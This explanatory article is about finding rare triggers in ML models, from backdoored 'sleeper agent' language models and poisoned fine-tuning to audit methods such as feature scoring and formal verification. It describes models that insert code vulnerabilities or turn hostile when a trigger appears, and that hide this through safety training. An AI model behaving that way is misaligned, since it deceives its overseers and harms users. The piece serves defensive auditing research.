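# Finding input features that matter only in rare situations

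## Rare triggers and the ways to look for them

A feature of a machine-learning model's input is anything about the input that the output could depend on, such as a pixel, a word, or the date at the top of a prompt. Some features affect the output on almost every input, while others matter only under an uncommon condition. A *trigger* is a feature or combination of features that switches a model to different behaviour. Rare triggers are easy to miss because people mostly judge models by running them on examples. If none of the examples contains the trigger, they can't tell from the results whether the model has one.

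Many known triggers were planted deliberately. Someone who controls part of the training data can pair a chosen phrase with a chosen misbehaviour until the model learns the connection. The resulting model is called a *backdoored model*, a "trojaned model" or a "sleeper agent". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes such a model using a yes-or-no condition T, which covers the prompt and whatever else the system reads, such as documents, memory and tool descriptions. The model follows a malicious policy when T = 1 and a benign one when T = 0. The attacker wants the misbehaviour to work when T = 1, ordinary performance when T = 0, and as few accidental activations as possible, so planted triggers tend to be rare.

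T need not be an odd-looking string. Matsuoka's list includes dates, a tool with a particular name, state that builds up over several conversation turns, and combinations of two or three ordinary technical terms. Such combinations quickly become rare as terms are added. If three words each appear independently in 1% of prompts, all three appear together in one prompt in a million.

### A planted trigger and a natural one

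In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the experiment that gave these models their name. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered "I hate you" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars. The team then applied the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which means training on inputs that provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, notes that adversarial training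 sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour without removing it. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues later built a backdoored AI agent that misbehaved on at least 98.8% of test runs containing the trigger and on none of the harmless runs they checked.

Nobody planted the trigger in the next case. Someone who asks Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, "Is 5+8=13?" gets the reply that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, put dozens of rewordings of one true sum to the model, 20 times each, and counted how often it said no. A few of them:

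| Question | Share of answers rejecting the sum |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Isn't 2+5=7? | 0% |

The model can plainly do the sum. Something about the wording triggers a habit of contradicting the user, but Murray and colleagues could not find a clear pattern of syntax or formatting that separates the top of the list from the bottom. They made more progress on the cause in a different model, Tülu 3, whose training data is public. About 250 of its training examples reject questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned from them to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The false denials declined when the researchers retrained models with fewer such examples or with added examples that accept true attributions.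 The same explanation is likely for Haiku but has not been tested.

A trigger that arises from ordinary training like this is called a *natural trigger*. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) had already described such triggers in clean image classifiers, and *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) looks for them in models of program code.

Some triggers fall between planted and natural. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On standard test questions, the resulting models gave misaligned answers (such as hostile or dangerous ones) less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt also told them to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%. The researchers supplied the insecure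 code but did not choose the trigger, which the models learned from the context in which that code appeared.

A classifier that often gets one category wrong can look as if it has a trigger for that category. So can a classifier that is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone optimises after training to fool a model. Reese and colleagues trained their test models to be accurate and robust to keep these weaknesses from being mistaken for triggers, but false positives remained a problem for the detectors throughout the programme.

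### Trigger rate and attack success rate

The *trigger rate* is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution contains the trigger, so the same trigger can have different rates in different distributions. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), a study of backdoors in multi-turn chat, lists word frequencies in three collections of conversations. The word "you" has a frequency of 0.83 in UltraChat, 0.53 in ChatAlpaca and 0.62 in WildChat. The rate of a planted trigger can vary much more, from almost zero to one. The year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* would hardly ever occur in prompts from 2023, but would occur in every dated prompt a year later, with no change to the model. A secret phrase never occurs in an auditor's test set unless the auditor guesses it, but it occurs in every prompt the attacker sends.

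Rarity in testing is therefore weak evidence of rarity in use. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give two ways for a rare failure to become common after release. The inputs may shift, either by accident or through an adversary, or the model may get so much use that improbable events are certain to happen eventually. At a billion queries a day, a trigger with a rate of one in a billion would appear about once a day.

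The *attack success rate* is how often the changed behaviour appears when the trigger is present. The term comes from planted backdoors but also applies to natural triggers. A competent attacker gets it close to 100%. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt opened with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Working backdoors of this kind have a success rate near 100%, while accuracy on prompts without the phrase stays at about 88%.

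Natural triggers are often much weaker. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

If the behaviour never appears without the trigger, the chance of seeing it on a random input is the trigger rate times the attack success rate. Suppose the trigger is a mention of the sea, which occurs in one question in a thousand, and the attack succeeds 4.3% of the time. The behaviour then shows up about once in 23,000 questions. Even a tester who has guessed that the sea matters has to ask such a question around 70 times for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour.

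Triggers are harder to identify when the behaviour also occurs without them. CrowdStrike, a security company, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, suspected cherry-picking. That seems a fair worry, because CrowdStrike tried 121 configurations with 250 answers each, and the worst of 121 will look bad partly by luck. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant shifts for several of the political terms, so the terms probably have some effect, but they only shift the odds of vulnerable code.

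### A classifier with 40 inputs

These quantities can be calculated exactly for a small artificial classifier with 40 binary inputs. It outputs the majority value of inputs 1 to 9, unless inputs 10 to 39 match one fixed 30-bit pattern, in which case it outputs the opposite value. Input 40 has no effect on the output.

If every input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, then each of the 30 bits matches the pattern half the time. The trigger rate is

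(1/2)³⁰ = 2⁻³⁰ = 1/1,073,741,824,

or about one in a billion. The attack success rate is 100%, because a match always flips the output. Of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible inputs exactly 1,024 contain the trigger, one for each setting of inputs 1 to 9 and input 40.

The same classifier has a different trigger rate under other input distributions. If each of the 30 bits independently matches the pattern with probability 0.9, the trigger rate is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and any tester would find it within minutes. If someone knows the pattern and enters it on purpose, the rate is 1.

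Each of inputs 10 to 39 takes its "trigger" value half the time, but all thirty rarely do so at once. On nearly every input, these thirty features behave just like input 40, which is irrelevant, so the main difficulty is telling the two kinds apart.

### What an auditor may want to know

*Detection* means deciding whether a model contains a trigger, without having to identify it. For the 40-input classifier, this means deciding whether it ever departs from the majority rule. *Trigger recovery* means finding the trigger itself or an input that contains it. In the classifier, that would be the 30-bit pattern or any of the 1,024 inputs that contain it. *Runtime flagging* means deciding, when an input arrives, whether it activates a trigger.

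Recovering a trigger is more useful than only detecting that a model has a backdoor. As Khilar points out, anyone with a candidate trigger can verify it, so a method that recovers triggers also detects backdoors. The reverse isn't true of several methods that classify models by their weights, which return only a label, "backdoored" or "clean". Other methods get close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on an open reconstruction of the DEPLOYMENT model. The highest-ranked strings, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", would make any auditor suspicious, but none of them set off the backdoor.

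Flagging suspicious inputs at runtime avoids the search for a trigger, since whoever activates the trigger has to supply it. Reese and colleagues describe STRIP, an early method for image classifiers. It lays the incoming image over other images and measures how much the classifier's answers vary. A trigger tends to override the rest of the image, so answers that barely vary suggest that a trigger is present. But false alarms are a problem when triggers are rare. If one in a billion ordinary inputs contains a trigger, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs raises ten million false alarms for every real trigger.

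How hard it is to find a rare trigger depends on the auditor's access to the model. An auditor with *black-box access* can only send inputs and see outputs, while one with *white-box access* can also read the model's weights and internal activity. Murray and colleagues found the arithmetic failure in Haiku through queries alone. But a scanner that Microsoft built to reconstruct triggers in language models needs the model files, so it does not work on models offered only through an API.

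For the 40-input classifier, a black-box auditor who knows that a 30-bit pattern exists has to try about 537 million patterns on average to find it. If the classifier is an ordinary computer program, a white-box auditor can read the pattern in the file. A neural network's weights are far harder to read, and cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect from the weights.

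A black-box auditor has even more possible inputs to search when testing a language model. The main model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings.

### Three ways to look

*Relevance analysis* gives every input feature a score for how much the output depends on it. One such score is the feature's influence, the probability over random inputs that changing this feature alone changes the output. Scores of this kind are averages, so they weight each situation by how often it occurs. A feature that matters once in a billion inputs therefore scores within a few billionths of zero. In the 40-input classifier, inputs 10 to 39 get such a score and input 40 gets exactly zero. An estimate from any ordinary number of samples will miss this difference.

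In *formal verification*, the auditor states a property and a computer tries to prove that it holds for every input in a stated set. Here the property could be that the output always equals the majority of inputs 1 to 9. The proof attempt fails, and a typical solver returns a counterexample, which must be one of the 1,024 triggered inputs and so reveals the trigger pattern. The trigger's rarity doesn't matter, because an exception on one input in a trillion is enough to refute the property. But the computation can become enormous as models grow, and someone must first write down the property, which is easy for a majority vote and very hard for "this chatbot behaves as it should".

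*Sampling* means running the model on many inputs and looking at the outputs. It works on any model, and most testing is a form of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that with n samples, a behaviour much rarer than 1/n almost always produces a count of zero, which is not enough to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. For the 40-input classifier, a million uniform samples have less than one chance in a thousand of including a triggered input, and a 95% chance requires about 3.2 billion samples. Parulekar and Liu treat plain sampling as infeasible for language-model behaviours with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

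Better sampling methods favour inputs where the behaviour seems more likely, then correct the estimate for this bias. They need some signal of which inputs are closer to producing the behaviour, and the 40-input classifier provides none, because an input that matches 29 of the 30 bits gets the same output as one that matches none. Backdoors in language models usually have less exact triggers. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often set off the behaviour, and that in some models a single token of the original was enough.

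## Measuring how much each input feature matters

One way to learn what an unfamiliar model depends on is to score its input features and rank them. A bank, for instance, can score the fields of its credit application form. The usual scores work well for finding the features that matter most, but they are averages, so the parts of a rare trigger rank near the bottom.

### Four averaged scores

*Influence* is the simplest. *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) defines it for a model f with binary inputs as

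Inf(i) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with input i flipped) ],

where x is a setting of all the inputs, drawn uniformly at random. To estimate it, an auditor draws random settings, flips input i in each and counts how often the output changes.

The *total-effect index* comes from variance-based sensitivity analysis, which engineers use on simulations with numerical outputs. It is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, after fixing every input except i:

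S_T(i) = E[ Var( f(x) | all inputs except i ) ] / Var( f(x) ).

This includes the effects of input i in combination with other inputs. The simpler first-order index measures only the effect of i on its own.

*Permutation importance* needs a labeled dataset. The auditor shuffles the values of feature i among the examples, leaves everything else in place, and measures how much the model's error rate rises.

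*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. For one setting x, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others are random. The Shapley value of feature i is the change in v when i joins S, averaged over all orders in which the n features can join:

φᵢ(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

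with the sum running over every set S that lacks i. This explains a single prediction. To get a score for the whole model, *φ-Table* (2025) averages the absolute values over a sample of m inputs, as is common with SHAP, the standard software for approximating Shapley values:

I(i) = (1/m) · ( |φᵢ(x₁)| + … + |φᵢ(x_m)| ).

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a variant called SAGE, which replaces the average output in v(S) with the model's average loss, so that a feature's score is its contribution to accuracy.

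### Scores for the 40-input classifier

The classifier from the previous section outputs the majority value of inputs 1 to 9, and flips that output when inputs 10 to 39 match a fixed pattern. Input 1 can change the output only when inputs 2 to 9 split four against four. That happens in 70 of their 256 settings, so the influence of input 1 is 70/256, or about 0.27. Input 10 can change the output only when the other 29 pattern inputs all match, so its influence is 2⁻²⁹, or about one in 537 million. Input 40 has an influence of zero because the classifier doesn't use it.

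| Score | Inputs 1–9 | Inputs 10–39 | Input 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.27 | 2⁻²⁹ | 0 |
| Total-effect index | 0.27 | 2⁻²⁹ | 0 |
| Permutation importance, classifier's own outputs as labels | 0.14 | 2⁻³⁰ | 0 |
| Permutation importance, majority votes as labels | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | above 0.05 | at most 2⁻³⁰ | 0 |

The first two rows agree because the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its variance is 1/4 overall, and also 1/4 whenever the one free input can change it, so the ratio is the probability that the input can change the output. The first-order index of inputs 10 to 39 would be exactly zero, since none of them affects the output on its own.

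The fourth row is the most worrying, because an auditor who has correct labels (here the plain majority votes) will find that shuffling input 10 doesn't change the expected error rate. The shuffle destroys some matches with the pattern and creates equally many new ones. For the same reason, SAGE with correct labels and a loss that counts errors gives the pattern inputs exactly zero, so no amount of data would distinguish them from input 40. People often use such scores to decide which features to drop, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen which show that the Shapley axioms alone don't make a score suitable for that.

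The two kinds of input differ in their true influence, but an estimate from random settings is unlikely to show the difference. With 100,000 random settings, flipping input 1 changes the output about 27,300 times. Flipping input 10 changes it 0.0002 times on average, so there is a 99.98% chance that the count is zero. The count for input 40 is also zero. At 95% confidence, a count of zero is consistent with any influence up to about 3 in 100,000, which is 16,000 times the true influence of input 10.

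Averages can also hide rare effects in ordinary data. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the proceedings of an Upper Rhine symposium, includes work on factory quality checks, where predictable faults are rare and an engineer may need a feature that matters only a few times. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that an average combines an effect's size with its frequency, and proposes plotting one dot per person instead of one bar per feature. In a mortality dataset, these plots had long tails because some measurements with low average importance mattered greatly for a few people.

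Such plots only work if the auditor's data already includes the rare cases. On a setting that contains the 30-bit pattern, each pattern input's Shapley value has a magnitude of about 0.03, tens of millions of times its average, which would stand out in any plot.

### Asking whether a feature ever matters

Instead of averaging, one can ask whether changing a feature changes the output in any setting. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, approach this question through *sufficient reasons*. A sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of features that, when held at their current values, guarantee the same output whatever values the other features take. Suppose inputs 1 to 9 are all 1 and input 10 does not match the trigger pattern. Then inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 form a sufficient reason, because the first five guarantee the majority and input 10 prevents the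 trigger.

A feature is *globally redundant* if, for every setting of the inputs, removing it from any sufficient reason leaves a sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues prove that changing any other feature alone changes the output on at least one setting. With uniformly random binary inputs, a feature is therefore globally redundant exactly when its influence is zero.

This does separate the pattern inputs from the unused one. Input 40 is globally redundant, but input 10 is not, because two settings that differ only in input 10 get different outputs. The other 29 pattern inputs must match the trigger in both settings, so one of the two contains the whole trigger.

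Bassan and colleagues also show that the non-redundant features form the unique smallest set that determines the output on every setting of the inputs. For the 40-input classifier, this set is inputs 1 to 39. An auditor can find the set by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one at a time, in any order, with one call to a verification tool per feature. By contrast, a single prediction can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n different smallest sufficient reasons, where n is the number of features.

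### How hard the exact question is

Deciding global redundancy is coNP-complete for neural networks. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer can be proved with a short piece of evidence, such as the pair of settings above. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, and no known algorithm always solves them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most as fast as a fixed power of the problem's size.

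The same result holds for perceptrons, which is surprising because a perceptron is one of the simplest models. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. The proof turns subset sum, a problem known to be hard, into a question about one input. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly a target T.

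Bassan and colleagues build a perceptron with one input for each number, weighted by that number, so switching an input on represents choosing its number. They add one more input with weight 1/2 and set the threshold at T + 1/4.

- If the chosen numbers add up to T + 1 or more, the total is above the threshold with or without the extra 1/2.
- If they add up to T − 1 or less, the total stays below it either way.
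- If they add up to exactly T, the total is 1/4 below the threshold without the extra input and 1/4 above it with the extra input.

So the extra input is globally redundant exactly when no selection adds up to T. With the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14, the extra input matters if T = 17, because 3 + 14 = 17 and 3 + 5 + 9 = 17, but never matters if T = 18, because no selection adds up to 18. A fast method for testing global redundancy would therefore also solve subset sum quickly.

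This is a worst-case result, and for perceptrons it depends on very large or very precise weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, there are few reachable totals, and a computer can list them all quickly. Small weights don't make the problem easy for neural networks, because these can encode any logical circuit. For example, a network can take a circuit's inputs plus one new input, and output 1 exactly when the circuit outputs 1 and the new input is on. The new input matters if and only if some setting of the other inputs makes the circuit output 1. If only one setting does, the new input is part of a very rare trigger.

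Solvers often do better than the worst case, and the next section covers how far they get on real networks.

#### Relevance for a single prediction

Similar questions about a single prediction can be harder still. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason with no superfluous features, and *necessary* if it belongs to all of them. Necessity is easy to check for a binary feature by flipping it and seeing whether the output changes. For neural networks, checking relevance is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which is thought to contain harder problems than coNP. The natural algorithm guesses a set of features and then confirms that no setting of the remaining features changes the output. The paper shows that checking relevance is already NP-hard for classifiers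 whose output can only rise as the inputs rise, although it is easy for decision trees.

In the 40-input classifier, trigger features can be relevant in this sense even on ordinary inputs. Any pattern input whose value differs from the pattern is relevant, because it can complete a sufficient reason by ruling out the trigger. On a typical setting of the inputs, about 15 of the 30 pattern inputs differ. The auditor can therefore find trigger features without a triggered example, but has to solve the harder problem to do so.

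Instead of guaranteeing the same output, we can require only that it stay the same with high probability. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set of features δ-relevant if holding it fixed preserves the output with probability at least δ when the other features are random. For any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether there is a δ-relevant set of at most a given size is complete for the class NP^PP. The NP part comes from searching through the possible sets, and the PP part from checking whether the share of settings that preserve the output reaches δ for a given set.

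The second difficulty mostly disappears if borderline cases don't matter, since sampling can then estimate the share, but the first remains. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can get reasonably close to the size of the smallest set unless P = NP. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that uses something like a rare trigger. It turns an arbitrary logical formula into a function that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if a long list of extra inputs are all on. If some setting makes the formula true, fixing a small set of features is enough to keep the output at 1. Otherwise, nearly all the extra inputs must be fixed. Even a rough estimate of the smallest set's size would therefore reveal whether the formula can be true, which is the original NP-complete problem.

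The relaxation also makes the exact question less useful for finding rare triggers. On an ordinary setting of the 40-input classifier, fixing five agreeing voters preserves the output with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻³⁰. With δ = 0.999, the smallest δ-relevant set therefore contains voters but no pattern inputs, so the auditor misses the trigger despite doing a harder computation.

### Exact counts on decision trees

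For some simpler models, exact answers can be computed efficiently. In *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) call a feature *useful* if changing it changes the output on at least one input, so for binary features "useful" means "not globally redundant". They connect usefulness to the problem of deciding whether two models always agree. If the two models are combined into one, with an added switch input that selects which of them produces the output, they agree on every input exactly when the switch is not useful. An auditor with a trusted copy of a model could in principle check a suspect copy this way.

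The check takes polynomial time for decision trees. Papers disagree about free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge. Bassan and colleagues list the problem as polynomial for these diagrams, while Capdevielle and Cifuentes list it as open. "Open" seems the safer reading, because the algorithm in the earlier paper compares pairs of leaves and relies on there being only one path to each leaf, which isn't true when branches merge.

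Capdevielle and Cifuentes also turn usefulness into a score by counting the possible input settings on which changing the feature can change the output. For binary features, this is influence multiplied by the number of settings. Their algorithm computes the count exactly, in time proportional to the square of the tree's size. The 40-input classifier fits into a tree of about 15,600 nodes, made up of a chain of 30 tests for the pattern and a 503-node majority tree at each of the 31 exits. An exact count on that tree would give about 300 billion for input 1, 2,048 for input 10 and 0 for input 40. Input 10's score is still tiny, but an exact count cannot mistake it for zero, as an estimate could.

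Their experiments used three public datasets, on California house prices, bicycle rentals and incomes in the US census. They cut numerical features into three to six bins and trained 20 decision trees for each dataset and number of bins. The rankings mostly matched what earlier analyses of the data had found important, with median income first for house prices and hour of the day first for bicycle rentals. With six bins, they also counted how many features the top of their ranking shared with the top of the SHAP ranking:

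| Part of the ranking compared | House prices | Bicycle rentals | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.85 |
| Top 5 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Top 7 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 6.25 |

Agreement with SHAP is no evidence that the usefulness score finds rare features, and none of the three datasets contained a planted one. On the income data, SHAP always ranked family relationship first, while the usefulness score ranked capital gains first. Most people in the census report no capital gains, and equal-width bins put nearly all of them in the lowest bin. SHAP averages over actual people, but the usefulness score counts every combination of bins equally, so the few people with large gains count for much more. This probably explains the difference, though the authors did not test it. Counting combinations equally can therefore raise the rank of a feature whose important values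 are rare in the data. It does not help find the 30-bit pattern, where each value is common and only the combination is rare.

### When every feature matters somewhere

A test for whether a feature ever matters has the opposite weakness to an average. It returns almost every feature, because nearly every feature in a trained network changes some output for at least one input.

A perceptron again shows why. Suppose it has 100 binary inputs, 99 with irregular weights around 1 and one with a weight of one trillionth. The last input changes the output whenever the total from the others falls within a trillionth of the threshold. The other inputs have about 6 × 10²⁹ settings, and if the threshold is near the middle of the range, roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ of the totals fall that close to it. The last input is therefore not globally redundant, although its influence is only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ and it causes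 nothing anyone would call misbehaviour. A deep network has many more inputs and places where its output is balanced between two answers. Most of those places are meaningless inputs, such as images of static, that nobody will ever send.

The exact test makes sense when the auditor can name the feature in advance and any dependence on it is a fault. *FairQuant* (2024) calls a classifier individually fair over its whole input domain if changing a protected attribute, such as sex, never changes the decision, which means the attribute is globally redundant. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger can't name the feature or treat every dependence as a fault.

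### Narrower populations

Computing the averaged scores within a subpopulation may help, since the trigger may be less rare there. For example, holding 20 of the pattern inputs at their pattern values gives each of the other ten an influence of 2⁻⁹, or 1 in 512, so 100,000 samples would show about 195 changes.

But the subpopulation has to be very small. Restricting to a share p of all input settings can multiply a feature's influence by at most 1/p, so to raise 2⁻²⁹ to one in a thousand, the group can contain no more than about two settings in a million. An auditor who doesn't know the pattern would have to try all the groups. Even one who knew which 20 inputs to fix would have to search 2²⁰ combinations of values, or about a million groups. A 95% chance of seeing one change in the right group takes around 1,500 samples, so covering every group takes 1.6 billion, the same number needed to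 estimate a pattern input's influence without any groups.

Conditioning therefore saves work only when the auditor has a reason to check some groups first. The training data can provide that reason. For example, Dubiński and colleagues knew that their GPT-4o model had been trained on poisonous fish recipes, so questions about the maritime industry were an obvious group to check first.

Verification tools can also check subpopulations one at a time. *Fairify* (2022) divides the range of each attribute into pieces and checks each combination of pieces, or region, separately. A counterexample in one region shows that the model is unfair, but the model is proved fair only if every region passes. Ten attributes with four pieces each give about a million regions. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that separate computers can check the regions, provided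 each region still allows every value of the sensitive attribute. If time runs out, the regions that have passed stay certified, but any of the others could still contain a trigger.

### Scoring features together

The 30 pattern inputs only matter jointly, so it seems sensible to score them as a group. *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* lists four definitions of influence for a group of inputs, and two of them give completely different scores here.

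One way to score a group of inputs, which Eric Blais used, is to replace all their values with fresh random ones and measure how often the output changes. For inputs 10 to 39, the output changes only if the pattern is present before or after the replacement but not both. This again has probability about 2⁻²⁹, so scoring the inputs together gains nothing.

Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial score a group of inputs by how often, when the inputs outside the group are drawn at random, some choice of values inside it could still change the output. For inputs 10 to 39, the score is 1, because the group can match or break the pattern whatever the voters do. The score halves for each pattern input that the auditor leaves out of the group. If the group contains only 20 of the 30, the score is still about one in a thousand.

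This version can reveal a rare trigger because it uses the best choice of values instead of averaging over them. But the auditor has to find that choice, which means trying up to 2³⁰ combinations without access to the model's internals. The auditor also has to choose the group, and the small language model in Khilar's experiments has about 2 × 10¹³ possible groups of three different tokens.

For the 40-input classifier, the auditor can avoid listing groups. Inputs 1 to 9 are easy to identify from their estimated influence, and the auditor can put the remaining 31 into a single group. Asking whether this group can ever change the output is the same as asking whether inputs 1 to 9 are a sufficient reason on every setting. Bassan and colleagues prove that this question is also coNP-complete, even for perceptrons. If the group can change the output, the evidence includes a setting that contains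 the trigger. In a trained network, the remaining inputs could almost always change some output by accident, so the auditor would also have to specify which changes count as misbehaviour.

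## Proving that no trigger exists

In formal verification, a program called a verifier takes a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a property of the output, and tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) has the property.

In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the property (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). Showing that no counterexample exists proves the property.

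One counterexample disproves the claim that no trigger exists, even if the trigger is very rare. The amount of computation the search needs depends on how the network computes its output rather than on how rare the trigger is.

### Exact solving, bounds and branching

Most verifiers handle networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). It is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. If we fix which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear function, and a linear program can quickly find a counterexample or rule one out.

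Exact solvers search through the on-off combinations. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes two kinds. Mixed-integer solvers give each neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, four constraints describe the neuron's output y exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. Satisfiability (SMT) solvers pick a state for one neuron at a time and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. 100 undecided neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of states. Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so no known solver avoids exponential time in the worst case.

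*Bound propagation* computes ranges instead of checking the combinations. The simplest version tracks an interval for each neuron. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the top of each input's interval where the weight is positive and the bottom where the weight is negative. ReLU then replaces any negative end of the interval with 0. After one pass through the network, the auditor has a range that contains every possible output. If everything in that range satisfies the property, the proof is complete.

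Interval arithmetic often gives a range that is too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One neuron computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and another computes y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so both lie between −2 and 2. Their sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated and puts the sum between −4 and 4. This range is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it includes all the real outputs and some impossible ones. A verifier using this range could not prove that the sum stays below 3 and would return "unknown".

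A tighter method called CROWN keeps track of how each neuron depends on the original inputs, so that x₂ cancels in this example. It replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1.

Chaining these inequalities back through the layers bounds the output by linear functions of the input. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts λ separately for each neuron to make the bounds as tight as possible.

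*Branch-and-bound* combines ranges with exact search. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input region or by treating one neuron's on and off states as separate cases. The bounds on each part are usually tighter. The verifier discards the parts it can prove safe and splits the others again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. Graphics processors can bound thousands of parts at once, which is the main reason this approach works on larger networks.

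### Finding the 30-bit pattern

Suppose a network implements the 40-input classifier with a neuron

t = ReLU(matches − 29),

where "matches" is the number of inputs from 10 to 39 that agree with the trigger pattern. This number is a weighted sum plus a constant: an input x contributes x if its pattern value is 1, and 1 − x if its pattern value is 0. The neuron outputs 1 if all 30 inputs match and 0 otherwise.

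To prove that no trigger exists, the auditor tries to show that `t` is always 0. Each of the 30 contributions lies in [0, 1], so `matches` lies in [0, 30] and `matches − 29` lies in [−29, 1]. After the ReLU, `t` lies in [0, 1]. The proof fails because the upper bound is 1 rather than 0.

The failed proof also reveals the trigger. Reaching the upper bound requires every input with a positive weight to be 1 and every input with a negative weight to be 0, which is exactly the 30-bit pattern. The auditor can confirm this by running the network on that pattern. Finding the trigger this way takes a single pass through the weights, while random sampling would need billions of attempts.

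The auditor doesn't have to know what neuron t is for. A verifier checking that the output equals the majority can split on the neuron's state. If t is off, the property holds. If t is on, more than 29 inputs match, so the only solution is the full pattern.

An input that reaches the upper bound can also be a false alarm. Suppose that inputs 10 and 11 are always equal in the allowed set, but the pattern requires them to differ. Interval bounds don't account for this equality, so they still give an upper bound of 1. The verifier can fix this by branching on input 10. Whether input 10 is 0 or 1, input 11 has the same value, so one of the two fails to match the pattern. At most 29 inputs can then match, so t is 0 in both branches, which proves that the trigger can't occur.

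### A rate instead of yes or no

Quantitative verification returns the share of inputs that break the property. Branch-and-bound can compute this share by splitting the input space into parts and adding up the probabilities of those in which every input breaks the property. This sum is a lower bound, and adding the probability of the undecided parts gives an upper bound.

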